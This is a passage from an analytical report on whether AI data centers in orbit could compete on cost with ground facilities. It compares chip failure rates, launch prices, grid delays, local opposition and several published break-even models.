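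Four chips are also too few to measure reliability. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, there is a 69 percent chance that all four survive the first year. If the failure rate is twice as high, the chance is still 45 percent, so a year without failures would be only weak evidence that the chips last well in space. At the rate Google measured, four chips running all the time would make about 35 silent errors a year, and these will make fewer because they run only in short sessions. Even after the two-satellite link test planned for 2027, Google would need years of results from many chips to know how often they fail.

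### Failed chips and spares

Forethought bases its estimate that 9 percent of computing would be lost each year on one of Meta's clusters on the ground, where 16,384 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. All of those failures together would amount to about 17 percent a year, so the estimate leaves out roughly half of them. A satellite's operator might be able to fix some of the omitted kinds of failure remotely, but not a broken cable or power supply.

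Conditions in space could raise or lower the failure rate. A satellite has no dust or humidity, and in a dawn-dusk orbit its temperature should stay fairly steady. But radiation can cause a short circuit inside a chip, and launch vibration may weaken connections.

A satellite that lost 9 percent of its computing capacity each year would have 62 percent left after five years and would average about 80 percent over that time. An operator that cared only about the total work done could therefore make up the loss with 25 percent more satellites, compared with Forethought's roughly 40 percent and Turyshev's 27 percent for slightly higher losses.

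The operator could instead install spare chips from the start. To have full capacity left after five years, it would need about 60 percent more chips, assuming that idle spares fail as often as working ones. In the middle version of the mass budget, those chips would add less than 600 kilograms. The chips would be a larger expense than the added mass, because Forethought prices computing hardware at about $25.6 million per megawatt, or $3.6 million for this satellite.

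Which approach is cheaper depends on the launch price. With spacecraft hardware at $8 million per megawatt, as *The $200/kg Threshold* assumes, one middle-weight satellite costs $5.9 million to build and launch at $200 per kilogram. A quarter more satellites would then add about $1.5 million for each satellite in the original fleet, compared with $2.3 million for spare chips. At $3,000 per kilogram, spare chips are the better choice, at $3.9 million rather than $5.5 million. **If launch becomes cheap, operators will have less reason to carry spares and more reason to let satellites decline and launch replacements.**

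Whole satellites can fail as well. Debris has been a small risk so far. Forethought reports no confirmed debris failures in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation. But a rack-scale satellite would be a much bigger target, with about 790 square meters of solar panels and 350 square meters of radiators on Turyshev's figures, compared with about 105 square meters of panels on a Starlink V2 Mini.

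### How long to keep a satellite in service

A longer life spreads the launch cost over more years, but the later years are worth less because some of the chips will have failed and the rest will be competing with newer chips on the ground. Turyshev therefore gives less weight to work done later in the satellite's life. The table shows launch costs calculated this way for the middle-weight satellite, in dollars per kilowatt of computing per year, at a launch price of $200 per kilogram.

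| Years in service | No failures | 9% of computing lost each year | Same losses, with ground chips improving 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,760 | 3,170 | 4,160 |
| 5 | 1,660 | 2,080 | 3,160 |
| 7 | 1,180 | 1,620 | 2,790 |

If nothing failed, keeping the satellite for seven years instead of five would cut the yearly launch cost by 29 percent. With chip failures, the saving falls to 22 percent. If the work that chips on the ground do per watt also improves by 20 percent a year, the saving falls to 12 percent. Building a satellite to last much longer than five years may therefore not be worthwhile, especially if it needs more shielding and propellant. A shorter life does have a drawback, since replacing outdated chips also means launching new solar panels and radiators.

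## What ground data centers cost in money and delay

The owner of a ground data center pays mainly for the facility, its computers and their electricity. The *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* from JLL, a commercial property company, forecasts that the building with its electrical and cooling systems will cost a worldwide average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026. Fitting it out with AI hardware can add up to $25 million per megawatt.

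Other estimates of the hardware cost are higher. The research group Epoch AI puts a typical large AI data center at $30 million per megawatt for computing hardware and $14 million for everything else, including land. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis priced a small cluster of 16 Nvidia chips, which draws 30.5 kilowatts, at about $32 million per megawatt for hardware and $12.5 million for the facility (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, *To Boldly Go*, 2026).

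The table spreads these sums over the years the equipment lasts, so they can be compared with an electricity bill. It uses JLL's figures, a five-year life for the hardware, and the 15-year life that Nishball and colleagues give a ground facility. The electricity cost of $930 is what an average US industrial customer with Google's efficiency would pay.

| Cost | Dollars per kilowatt per year | Share of total |
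|---|---|---|
| AI hardware ($25 million per megawatt over 5 years) | 5,000 | 75% |
| Shell and core ($11.3 million per megawatt over 15 years) | 750 | 11% |
| Electricity | 930 | 14% |
| **Total** | **6,680** | **100%** |

The hardware alone costs more each year than the most expensive electricity in Google's range, about $3,000.

The table leaves out interest, staff, maintenance and taxes, so it overstates electricity's share. Epoch AI includes those costs in a model of a one-gigawatt American site and gets a total of $8,500 per kilowatt per year. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, which puts the electricity bill at about $590, or 7 percent of the total. Nishball and colleagues reach a similar split in their estimate of $2.37 for an hour of one chip's time on the ground, with $1.81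 for hardware, $0.36 for the facility and $0.21 for operations, mostly electricity.

Electricity would matter more if chips became cheaper. If the hardware cost half as much, electricity's share in the table would rise from 14 to 22 percent.

### How much orbit could save

An orbital data center has no electricity bill, which saves at most 14 percent of the cost in the table. It also needs no building, and if the satellite's structure and radiators were free, this would raise the total saving to $1,680 per kilowatt per year, a quarter of the cost.

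That $1,680 has to pay for everything that orbit adds. At Google's $200 threshold, launching the middle-weight satellite from the previous section would cost $1,660 a year, leaving $20 for the solar panels, radiators and the rest of the spacecraft.

The other three-quarters of the cost is the hardware, and an orbital operator gets less work out of it. At the 9 percent yearly loss that Forethought assumes, about a fifth of the hardware's capacity over five years is lost. The lost capacity is worth $1,000 a year, slightly more than the whole electricity bill. A ground operator also has to buy spares, but Nishball and colleagues allow at most 5 percent for them, or about $250 a year.

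Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of chips in ground clusters fail each year in ways that need a technician. At those rates, the loss in orbit would be smaller, at $360 to $700 worth of hardware a year.

Idle chips are expensive for the same reason. Each 1 percent of the year the computers are idle wastes $50 of hardware per kilowatt. The memory errors described in the previous section could waste 19 percent of a large training job's computing time, or $950 per kilowatt.

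### What a year of delay costs

The best argument for computing in orbit is how long it takes to get power on the ground. JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection at more than four years in the main data center markets. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), lists waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, but one to three years for the United States as a whole.

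Expanding the grid takes longer than building a data center. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* gives 5 to 15 years for new grid infrastructure and one to three for a data center. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind, solar and battery projects as well as large electricity users. Nishball and colleagues estimate that spare capacity on the main US grids fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025 and will run out in 2027.

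Delay is expensive because a running data center earns so much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American site with a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. At full capacity, it would bring in nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay would reduce the site's value by $543 million, because it would postpone that income and tie up money already spent. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the value by $441 million.

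A one-year delay therefore costs about $5,430 per kilowatt of computing. The middle-weight satellite weighs 41 kilograms per kilowatt, so a company that avoided a one-year wait by going into orbit could afford about $130 more per kilogram for launch. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, a company that avoided a four-year wait could afford about $520 more per kilogram.

These sums are large compared with Google's $200 threshold, which suggests that a company in a hurry might rationally use orbit even while it was still more expensive. But current launch prices are too high for that. At $2,450 per kilogram, the lowest estimate for Google's 2029 flight, launching the same satellite would cost about $100,000 per kilowatt, several times what a four-year head start would be worth.

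### Opposition from voters

A data center also needs community support, which JLL ranks second among the things developers look for in a site, after how soon they can get power. Fortune (2026) reported in January that local and state-level pushback had affected two-thirds of the projects one tracker was following. In Indiana alone, a campaigner counted more than a dozen projects that had lost rezoning petitions.

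On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were angry about utility costs and pollution.

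Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit rules out almost any site built for large-scale AI. Five other communities approved outright bans. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

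The votes are strong evidence of public feeling but weaker evidence that companies will run out of land. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory, and the binding measures cover a few dozen communities out of thousands nationwide. A developer turned away from one Ohio town can try another state. Moving mainly causes delay, which is expensive, but bans would push computing into orbit only if they ruled out most other sites on the ground.

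Satellite operators need permission too. Forethought notes that SpaceX had to apply to the US communications regulator for its planned constellation of up to a million data center satellites. The dawn-dusk orbit that Google wants is also a narrow part of low Earth orbit, with room for far fewer satellites than the whole.

### When ground power might run out

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, argues that shortages of electricity, turbines and permits could make orbit the cheapest place for AI within about three years. Nishball and colleagues agree that scarcity is the right reason to consider orbit but think much more capacity can be built on the ground first. They compare the argument to the "peak oil" theory of the 1970s, which held that oil production was about to hit a geological limit. But higher prices made it worthwhile to drill in harder places.

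They expect data centers to follow a similar path through four sources of power, each larger or harder to use than the last:

| Source of power | Cost of the facility per megawatt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | $12–15 million | Waiting times |
| Converted bitcoin mines and other sites that already have power | $10–15 million | About 8–10 gigawatts available soon |
| Generators on site | $15–20 million | Turbine supply and air permits |
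| New factories to make more turbines, transformers and other equipment | More than $20 million | Steel, copper and skilled labor |

Nishball and colleagues argue that demand would have to exhaust the first four sources of capacity before orbit became economically viable. They estimate that these four together could raise the world's data center capacity outside China from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to 338 in 2030.

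Based on the estimates in *The $200/kg Threshold*, building the middle-weight satellite without its computers and launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost about $3,260 per kilowatt per year. By a rough calculation, a ground operator paying $930 per kilowatt per year for electricity would reach the same total only if the facility cost about $35 million per megawatt, three times JLL's average. Chip failures in orbit would raise that break-even cost, and more expensive electricity on the ground would lower it.

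Construction costs have risen about 7 percent a year, from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025. At that rate, they would reach $35 million in about 17 years. A severe shortage could raise them much faster. Nishball and colleagues model one such case, in which additions of ground capacity peak in 2028 and stay low for decades while chip production keeps growing. In that case, orbit would be the only place left to put large numbers of new chips.

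**In 2026, though, the main shortage is of chips, not power.** Nishball and colleagues expect that for the next few years, data centers will have room for more chips than chipmakers can supply. Moving to orbit would not relieve that shortage, and chip failures there could make it worse. Orbit becomes more attractive only if chip factories expand faster than power supplies do.

### Cheaper ways around the grid

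Companies that can't wait for the grid are mostly burning gas on site. xAI's Colossus data center in Tennessee uses turbines with a capacity of roughly 460 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, relies partly on gas and had its first 147 megawatts energized in 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that on-site power can get a project running a year or more sooner.

It costs more than average grid power. Nishball and colleagues put the full cost at $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour. At Google's efficiency, that is $1,060 to $1,640 per kilowatt per year, or $130 to $710 more than the average industrial bill. Even at the top of that range, the extra cost over five years is about $3,500 per kilowatt, less than the $5,430 lost in a one-year delay.

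Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers wait two to three years or more for large gas turbines, and that GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out through 2028. They call on-site gas a partial solution because it is hard to scale to the largest sites and most operators plan to switch to the grid eventually. Gas also does little to satisfy neighbors who object to pollution, and some large tenants avoid it for environmental reasons.

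Solar power avoids the emissions and most of the turbine queue. Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data center with a grid connection would cost $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. An off-grid site running only on solar panels and batteries would cost $42.5 billion, 13 percent more. Under optimistic assumptions, a site using solar with gas as a backup would cost $36.8 billion, slightly less than the grid-connected one.

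Without the hardware, the off-grid sites cost about $3,380 per kilowatt per year with solar and batteries alone, and about $2,240 with solar and gas backup. Orbit costs $3,260 at Google's threshold launch price of $200 per kilogram, but that figure excludes operations and failures. Launching a quarter more satellites to make up for failures would raise it to about $4,100, before paying for the extra chips. On these estimates, solar with gas backup is clearly cheaper than orbit at Google's threshold. Solar with batteries alone is cheaper by a smaller amount, and a lower launch price could make orbit the cheaper of the two.

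Some data centers could get onto the existing grid sooner by agreeing to use less power at busy times. The IEA estimates that these flexible connections could make room for 750 to 900 gigawatts of the projects now waiting, and that better grid technology could add 450 to 700. A data center that had to shut down completely for 1 percent of the year would waste less than $60 of hardware and building costs per kilowatt, far less than the likely losses from failed chips in orbit.

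A company willing to put its computers in orbit could also build in a remote desert, which has space for solar panels and fewer neighbors to object, and which technicians can still reach. Distance can slow responses from a remote site, but this is also true of orbit. Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying data between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way when no ground station is nearby.

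Construction on the ground has continued despite the delays. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, based on satellite tracking, that the capacity of data centers designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, an average across sites that wait for the grid and sites that generate their own power.

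Putting data centers in orbit does not yet shorten the wait. Google's New Glenn flight is due a little over two years after the booking and will carry several racks of computing. Matching the first 147 megawatts at Abilene would take more than 1,000 satellites of 140 kilowatts each. Other launch companies are already selling flights into the 2030s, so an operator that chose orbit to avoid waiting for electricity would still have to wait for a launch.

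## Models that compare the full cost of orbital and ground computing

An orbital operator has to buy satellites as well as rocket flights, so a full-cost comparison has to price both. Turyshev does this with a simple formula. It adds the launch price per kilogram to the cost of building each kilogram of satellite, then multiplies the sum by the mass per kilowatt of computing. For orbit to compete, the result, plus the costs of communications and operations, must be no higher than the cost of a ground facility:

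(launch price + build cost) × mass per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ ground facility cost

The launch price and build cost are in dollars per kilogram, and the other costs are in dollars per kilowatt of computing. Chips appear on neither side, because Turyshev assumes they cost about the same in both places. Rearranging the formula gives the full-cost break-even price:

break-even launch price = (ground facility cost − communications − operations) ÷ mass per kilowatt − build cost

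JLL's average ground facility costs $11,300 per kilowatt. With an allowance of $8,000 per kilowatt for building everything on the satellite except the computers, matching that cost leaves $3,300 per kilowatt for launch. The middle-weight satellite in *The $200/kg Threshold* has a mass of 41.4 kilograms per kilowatt, so its break-even launch price is $80 per kilogram. If communications and operations cost another $1,000 per kilowatt, the break-even price falls to $56.

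Under this formula, if the satellite cost $11,300 per kilowatt to build, as much as the ground facility, the break-even launch price would be zero. If it cost any more, the ground facility would be cheaper even if launch were free.

By Nishball and colleagues' estimates, satellites in 2026 are well past that point. They priced a small orbital data center that has 16 Nvidia chips and draws 30.5 kilowatts. Everything except the computing hardware costs $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. The remaining $1.5 million is almost four times their $382,000 estimate for the equivalent ground facility.

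### Adding electricity and working life

Turyshev's first formula compares only upfront costs. It omits electricity, which understates the cost of ground computing, and ignores how long a building lasts, which overstates it. Turyshev's second formula adds electricity, spreads the cost of each asset over its working life, and raises the orbital cost to allow for failures.

A simplified comparison uses only numbers from the previous section. A ground facility costs about $750 per kilowatt per year when spread over 15 years, and electricity adds $930, for a total of about $1,680. Over a satellite's five-year life, that comes to $8,400 per kilowatt, so an operator would have to build and launch the satellite for no more than that to compete.

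The middle-weight satellite costs $8,000 per kilowatt to build, which leaves $400 per kilowatt for launch, a break-even price of about $10 per kilogram. Charging 8 percent interest on both the orbital and ground systems raises that price to about $24. If 10 percent of satellites fail each year, Turyshev's correction raises the cost of each unit of computing by 27 percent. The operator can then afford only $6,600 per kilowatt, less than the $8,000 it costs to build the satellite, so even a free launch would not break even.

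The table shows the full-cost break-even price under the same assumptions, with failures but without interest, for the three weights of satellite and three possible build costs:

| Cost of the satellite without computers | Light (21 kg per kilowatt) | Middle (41 kg) | Heavy (78 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million per megawatt | $217 per kilogram | $112 | $60 |
| $4 million per megawatt | $123 per kilogram | $63 | $34 |
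| $8 million per megawatt | None | None | None |

These prices leave out operations, ground stations and the chips that go to waste in failed satellites, so the true break-even prices would be lower. Even so, only the lightest and cheapest satellite in the table could compete at Google's $200 threshold. **For a satellite of any weight, the build cost decides whether a break-even launch price exists at all.**

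### Which uses suit orbit

Turyshev gives a range of break-even values because ground facilities vary so much in cost. A satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt breaks even at $250 per kilogram, including construction and launch, if a ground facility costs $10,000 per kilowatt. The break-even value rises to $500 if the facility costs $20,000 per kilowatt and $1,000 if it costs $40,000. The $250 limit is much stricter than Google's $200, which covers only launch. The $1,000 limit applies only if the ground facility costs more than three times JLL's average.

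Communications reduce the allowance further. Turyshev considers a one-megawatt satellite with a laser that can send 200 gigabits per second to the ground. The satellite is in view of a ground station only about a fifth of the time, and clouds block some of those passes. It would average about 26 gigabits per second, or 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing.

The operator could instead pay another satellite network to relay the data. For a satellite that runs at 80 percent of capacity and moves 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, the operator would pay about $1,050 per kilowatt per year at one cent per gigabyte, which is more than the $930 it would save on electricity. Relaying data for a job that runs for hours and returns a small answer would cost much less.

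For this reason, Turyshev expects orbital computing to make sense first for data that is already in space. A computer on an Earth-observation satellite can discard cloudy images instead of sending them down, which saves scarce radio or laser time. That can be worthwhile even if each calculation costs more than on the ground. Computers on a communications network are also promising because they can share satellites and ground stations the network already needs.

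Suncatcher would have neither advantage if Google used it to replace ground data centers for customers on Earth. Turyshev thinks computing in orbit for such customers could compete only if the satellites were light, long-lived, and very cheap to build and launch. Even then, it would suit jobs that need a lot of computing but little data and can tolerate delays, such as large simulations, rather than services that constantly exchange data with users.

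### What the models find

*The $200/kg Threshold*, like Turyshev, leaves out chips. It compares the cost of building and launching a satellite with that of a ground facility at $10 million to $14 million per megawatt. The break-even launch price is $94 to $282 per kilogram for the light version of the satellite, $48 to $145 for the middle one and $26 to $77 for the heavy one. The paper concludes that orbit could probably compete widely at launch prices of roughly $50 to $150 per kilogram. These figures omit electricity and the difference in working life. They also assume the same $8 million build cost for every version, although the light one would probably cost more because it needs the most advanced panels and radiators.

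A June 2026 estimate by Brendan Lynch, an analyst at the British bank Barclays, was much less favorable to orbit. He put the cost of an orbital data center at about $51 billion per gigawatt over five years, compared with $16 billion on the ground, as 董 reported in *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家*. The ground figure is too low to include AI chips, which alone cost about $25 billion per gigawatt, but it closely matches the cost of JLL's average facility plus five years of electricity at $930 per kilowatt per year.

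Nearly all of the $51 billion is the upfront cost, which Lynch puts at about $50 million per megawatt. At the Falcon Heavy launch price Lynch cites, about $1,500 per kilogram, that would cover launching at most 33 kilograms per kilowatt, even if the satellite itself cost nothing. The Barclays estimate therefore applies to an industry with today's rockets and is of little use for predicting costs at $100 per kilogram.

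Lynch also says that orbital data centers need radiation-hardened chips, which are more than 100 times slower than ordinary data center chips. Google's radiation tests and Starcloud's use of an ordinary Nvidia chip in orbit suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for low orbits and lifetimes of about five years.

Forethought counts $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt in every scenario, on the ground and in orbit. It spreads the cost of ground infrastructure over 20 years but assumes that orbital infrastructure must be replaced after five. It estimates that a gigawatt at a grid-connected site costs $37.6 billion over five years. The same capacity in orbit costs $48.2 billion (28 percent more) at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion (7 percent less) at $100 and $30.3 billion (19 percent less) at $50.

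Those scenarios assume lighter equipment and better radiators as the launch price falls. Equipment is 17 percent lighter than on the ground in the $100 case and 54 percent lighter in the $50 case. A company that paid $50 per kilogram for launch but had to fly heavier equipment than that case assumes would save less than the scenario projects.

Nishball and colleagues also include the cost of chips. They estimate that running one chip for an hour in 2026 costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for spare chips and interruptions from radiation raises the costs to $10.91 and $2.49, which makes orbit more than four times as expensive. In their base case, the gap narrows to about 30 percent by the early 2030s and closes around 2040.

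Turyshev has since produced a full comparison too, according to Tomaswick (2026) in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, orbital data centers would still cost 19 to 29 percent more than those on the ground. Costs would be equal only if ground electricity rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure is plausible, because at the efficiency of Google's data centers, an increase from 10 to 25 cents would add about $1,430 per kilowatt per year. This is 21 percent of the $6,680 total in the previous section, which is within the 19 to 29 percent gap.

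The table compares the models' assumptions. Masses and build costs marked "about" are rough calculations from each model's other figures.

| Model | Launch price ($ per kg) | Mass per kilowatt of computing (kg) | Satellite cost without chips or launch ($ million per megawatt) | Satellite's working life (years) | Chips counted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | Model solves for it | 40 | Part of the result | 5 in examples | No | Launch and satellite together must cost $250–1,000 per kg |
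| *The $200/kg Threshold* | Model solves for it | 41 (21–78) | 8 | Not part of the break-even | No | Break-even at roughly $50–150 per kg |
| Barclays, reported by 董 | About 1,500 | At most 33 | 50 including launch | 5 | Apparently not | $51 billion per gigawatt, against $16 billion |
| Forethought, conservative | 250 | About 44 | About 5 | 5 | Yes | $48.2 billion per gigawatt, against $37.6 billion |
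| Forethought, median | 100 | About 35 | About 3 | 5 | Yes | $35.0 billion per gigawatt, against $37.6 billion |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | 1,400–1,800 | About 29–37 | About 49 | 5, rising to 10 from 2032 | Yes | More than four times ground cost, equal around 2040 |
| Turyshev's later model, reported by Tomaswick | 100 | – | – | 4 for computers | Yes | 19–29% more than ground |

### Why the results differ

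Most of the models have fairly similar central figures for mass, between about 29 and 44 kilograms per kilowatt. Their figures for the cost of the satellite vary far more. Forethought's median case implies about $3 million per megawatt, *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8 million, and Nishball and colleagues' 2026 example implies $49 million.

With Forethought's own figure for satellite cost, its median orbital design would cost the same as the grid-connected ground site at a launch price of about $150 per kilogram. Raising the satellite cost to $8 million per megawatt would lower that break-even price to about $20 per kilogram. At that higher satellite cost and a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the orbital data center would cost about $41 billion, which is 10 percent more than the ground site instead of 7 percent less.

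Neither satellite cost estimate is based on a real product, and Forethought's lower figure depends on factories that don't yet exist. Nishball and colleagues use current technology, but they price a single small system, so their figure includes the full amount of costs that a large fleet would share.

Some outside estimates assume much lighter satellites. The consulting firm BCG estimates that launching one gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost roughly $30 billion, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Bain, another consulting firm, expects a gigawatt to need roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, which implies at most 22 kilograms per kilowatt. Both figures are close to the light satellite in *The $200/kg Threshold*, so launch costs would roughly double with that paper's middle-weight satellite.

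Lenders and investors charge more for unproven projects. Nishball and colleagues assume a cost of capital of 15 percent for orbit in 2026 and 10.3 percent for the ground. The higher rate raises the hourly cost of the same computing hardware from $1.81 to $2.00. Flight control and communications add $0.36, bringing the total to $2.36 an hour before paying for a satellite or a launch. Computing on the ground costs $2.37 an hour in total, so an operator in orbit would have only one cent an hour left for both if it were to match that cost.

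They expect both penalties to shrink by the mid-2030s, when the cost of capital should be the same in both places and orbital operations should cost as little as $0.15 an hour. If ground costs stayed at their 2026 level, that would leave about $0.41 an hour for the satellite and its launch. By a rough calculation, that would pay for about $7 million per megawatt over five years. The satellite and launch together cost about $102 million per megawatt in 2026, so their cost would have to fall by about 93 percent, even without allowing for failures.

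Nishball and colleagues assume that, starting in 2032, robots in space will extend a satellite's life to ten years. At a 10.3 percent cost of capital, the operator could then afford nearly $12 million per megawatt instead of $7 million. Much of the cost convergence they project by 2040 therefore depends on routine robotic repair of orbital data centers, which nobody has demonstrated.

Robots might also replace only the computers and leave the solar panels and radiators in place. Tomaswick reports that in Turyshev's later model this cuts the mass of replacement cargo by 43 percent but the cost of each calculation by only 10 percent, because the new chips are expensive. If the robots replaced the main AI chips but kept the old memory and networking equipment, computing would cost 15 percent more than if they replaced all the computer hardware, because slow data transfer would hold back the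 new chips.

Including chips in a model lowers the ratio of orbital to ground costs, because chips add the same amount to both. In Barclays' model, which leaves chips out, an orbital data center costs 3.2 times as much as its ground equivalent. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion of computing hardware to each side would lower the ratio to 1.8, though the difference in dollars would stay the same.

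*Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), the Futurum Group's summary of a podcast, argues that the cost gap between orbital and ground computing is narrowing. In the podcast, Brendan Burke, a research director at the firm, puts orbital computing at about $75 per watt before chips, compared with $17 on the ground. The summary bases its argument on Nvidia's guidance for its next large systems, which points toward $100 per watt. But that figure appears to include the computers, which an orbital operator would also have to buy, so comparing it with costs before chips can mislead. More expensive chips would raise costs in both places without narrowing the gap in dollars.

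Other published totals do include computers. SatNews (2026) reports that BNP Paribas, a French bank, estimates a gigawatt in orbit would cost more than $100 billion at current launch prices, compared with about $50 billion on the ground. The bank thinks orbital data centers could become viable once launch prices fall below about $300 per kilogram. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, puts a gigawatt in orbit at $170 billion, three times its estimate for the ground, according to a news article reposted on an investors' forum as *Data Centers In Space Space space*. About $100 billion of the orbital total is for satellites and launch.

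BNP Paribas' $300 per kilogram is high compared with the break-even prices in the other models. At that price, launching a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $12 million per megawatt. That is slightly more than JLL's average for a ground facility, and the operator would still have to buy the satellite. Orbit could be viable at $300 only if the satellite were much lighter or computing on the ground were unusually expensive.

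Forethought thinks orbit could match present-day ground costs within three to five years of May 2026 if Starship stays on schedule, whereas Nishball and colleagues expect parity around 2040 in their base case. Part of the difference comes from Forethought's launch cost estimate, which assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, SpaceX flies each stage ten times, and every flight carries 150 tonnes. These assumptions give a cost of about $93 per kilogram, close to the $100 in Forethought's median case.

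That figure is SpaceX's launch cost, without any profit. At the 75 percent margin that Google uses as an upper estimate, a customer would pay about $370 per kilogram. SpaceX could therefore reach Forethought's break-even point while Google still paid more than three times as much for launch.

Shortages on the ground could bring cost parity forward. In Nishball and colleagues' scarcity case, which they name after Elon Musk, orbital costs come close to matching ground costs by the early 2030s. Orbit could also attract customers before then. At 2026 ground costs, a 30 percent premium for orbital computing would be about $17,000 per kilowatt over five years, roughly the cost of a three-year delay at the previous section's estimate of $5,430 a year. But to recover that premium, an orbital operator would have to begin computing three years before the ground developer, so it would need satellites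 and rockets ready while the ground developer was still waiting for power.

### The industry's optimistic case

The industry's best argument is that mass production could make satellites far cheaper than current spacecraft. SpaceX already launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. Forethought reports that Starlink uses ordinary silicon solar cells, which cost about $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, while traditional space-grade cells cost $50 to $100 per watt. At the traditional price, solar cells alone would cost more than $50 million per megawatt of computing, and orbital computing could not compete even if launches were free.

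Ordinary cells wear out faster in space. Forethought assumes they lose 8 percent of their output each year, so an array has to start out about 52 percent larger to produce enough power after five years. It estimates that, even with the extra panels, an array like the one on SpaceX's newer V3 satellite would cost only about $1.2 million per megawatt. That would leave a little room in a $3 million budget for the rest of the satellite.

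Starlink satellites don't carry radiators, pumps and power systems on the scale that dense racks of AI chips need, and nobody has a production line for systems that large. Forethought expects companies to solve this while Starship is becoming cheap, because they have strong financial reasons to. Starlink's history makes that believable, but the cost of an AI satellite will remain a guess until someone builds a few hundred.

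Designers can also save mass by building the computers, panels and radiators as one machine. Forethought estimates that a stripped-down solar array would weigh 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous power, compared with 17.6 for one like Starlink's. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the lighter array would save about $0.9 million in launch costs and $0.4 million in hardware costs per megawatt. Nishball and colleagues expect operators to use smaller, more specialized chips than today's data centers do. Those chips might be easier to cool.

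董 reports that a startup called Cowboy Space wants to turn the rocket's upper stage into the satellite. An upper stage has to reach orbit anyway, and most are then thrown away, so using its structure for the satellite could reduce the mass the company has to launch. Cowboy Space has applied for permission to operate 20,000 of these units and hopes to launch its first rockets in 2028. It would give up the savings from recovering the upper stage, and would have to compete with fully reusable rockets such as Starship.

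Starcloud has the most hardware experience of the startups. Its first satellite, launched in November 2025, weighs 60 kilograms and has about one kilowatt of power, so it is no lighter per kilowatt than the larger designs in the table. The company plans a 10-kilowatt satellite in 2027, one of about 200 kilowatts in 2028, and eventually a fleet of 88,000. For its largest systems, it has proposed that rockets deliver computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central structure. Physical connections between modules would avoid the limits of laser links, but crews or robots would have to assemble the structure in space.

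Forethought examined Starcloud's published cost estimates and found them too optimistic, but said the company might have engineering ideas that Forethought had missed. Starcloud also needs to convince investors. It raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to Altman Solon's *Data Centers in Space* (2026).

SpaceX has the strongest position because it makes both the satellites and the rockets, so it would pay only its own cost for each launch, with no profit margin added. That advantage is smaller while rockets are scarce, since SpaceX could sell the same capacity to customers. The company told investors that it wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year and that this would improve "token economics", meaning the cost of the text and other output that AI models produce.

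None of the models here supports Musk's prediction in its main case that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Musk also has a large personal stake in orbital computing. Nishball and colleagues report that SpaceX has promised him up to 302 million shares, worth roughly $30 billion to $60 billion at the prices they considered, for delivering 100 terawatts of computing a year outside Earth.

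Publishers of cost models also have interests, though less direct ones. Nishball and colleagues' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the model behind their figures, so it benefits from public interest in orbital computing whether or not orbit can compete with the ground. Barclays and BNP Paribas serve investors, and the consultancies sell advice to companies entering the market. Turyshev did the first study under a NASA contract, and Forethought is a research group, so neither has an obvious financial reason to prefer orbit or the ground.

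## The cost objections reported in November 2026

The month's highest cost estimate came from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, who estimated that a data center in orbit would cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. Barclays and Wood Mackenzie had both estimated about three times as much.

Corio made the remark at the WTF Summit, a conference that the technology news outlet The Information held in Napa Valley, California. The Information reported it in *Google Energy Chief*, a newsletter. Other outlets had repeated it by 2 November, 17 days before Google announced its Blue Origin booking. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* gave a longer account on 8 November.

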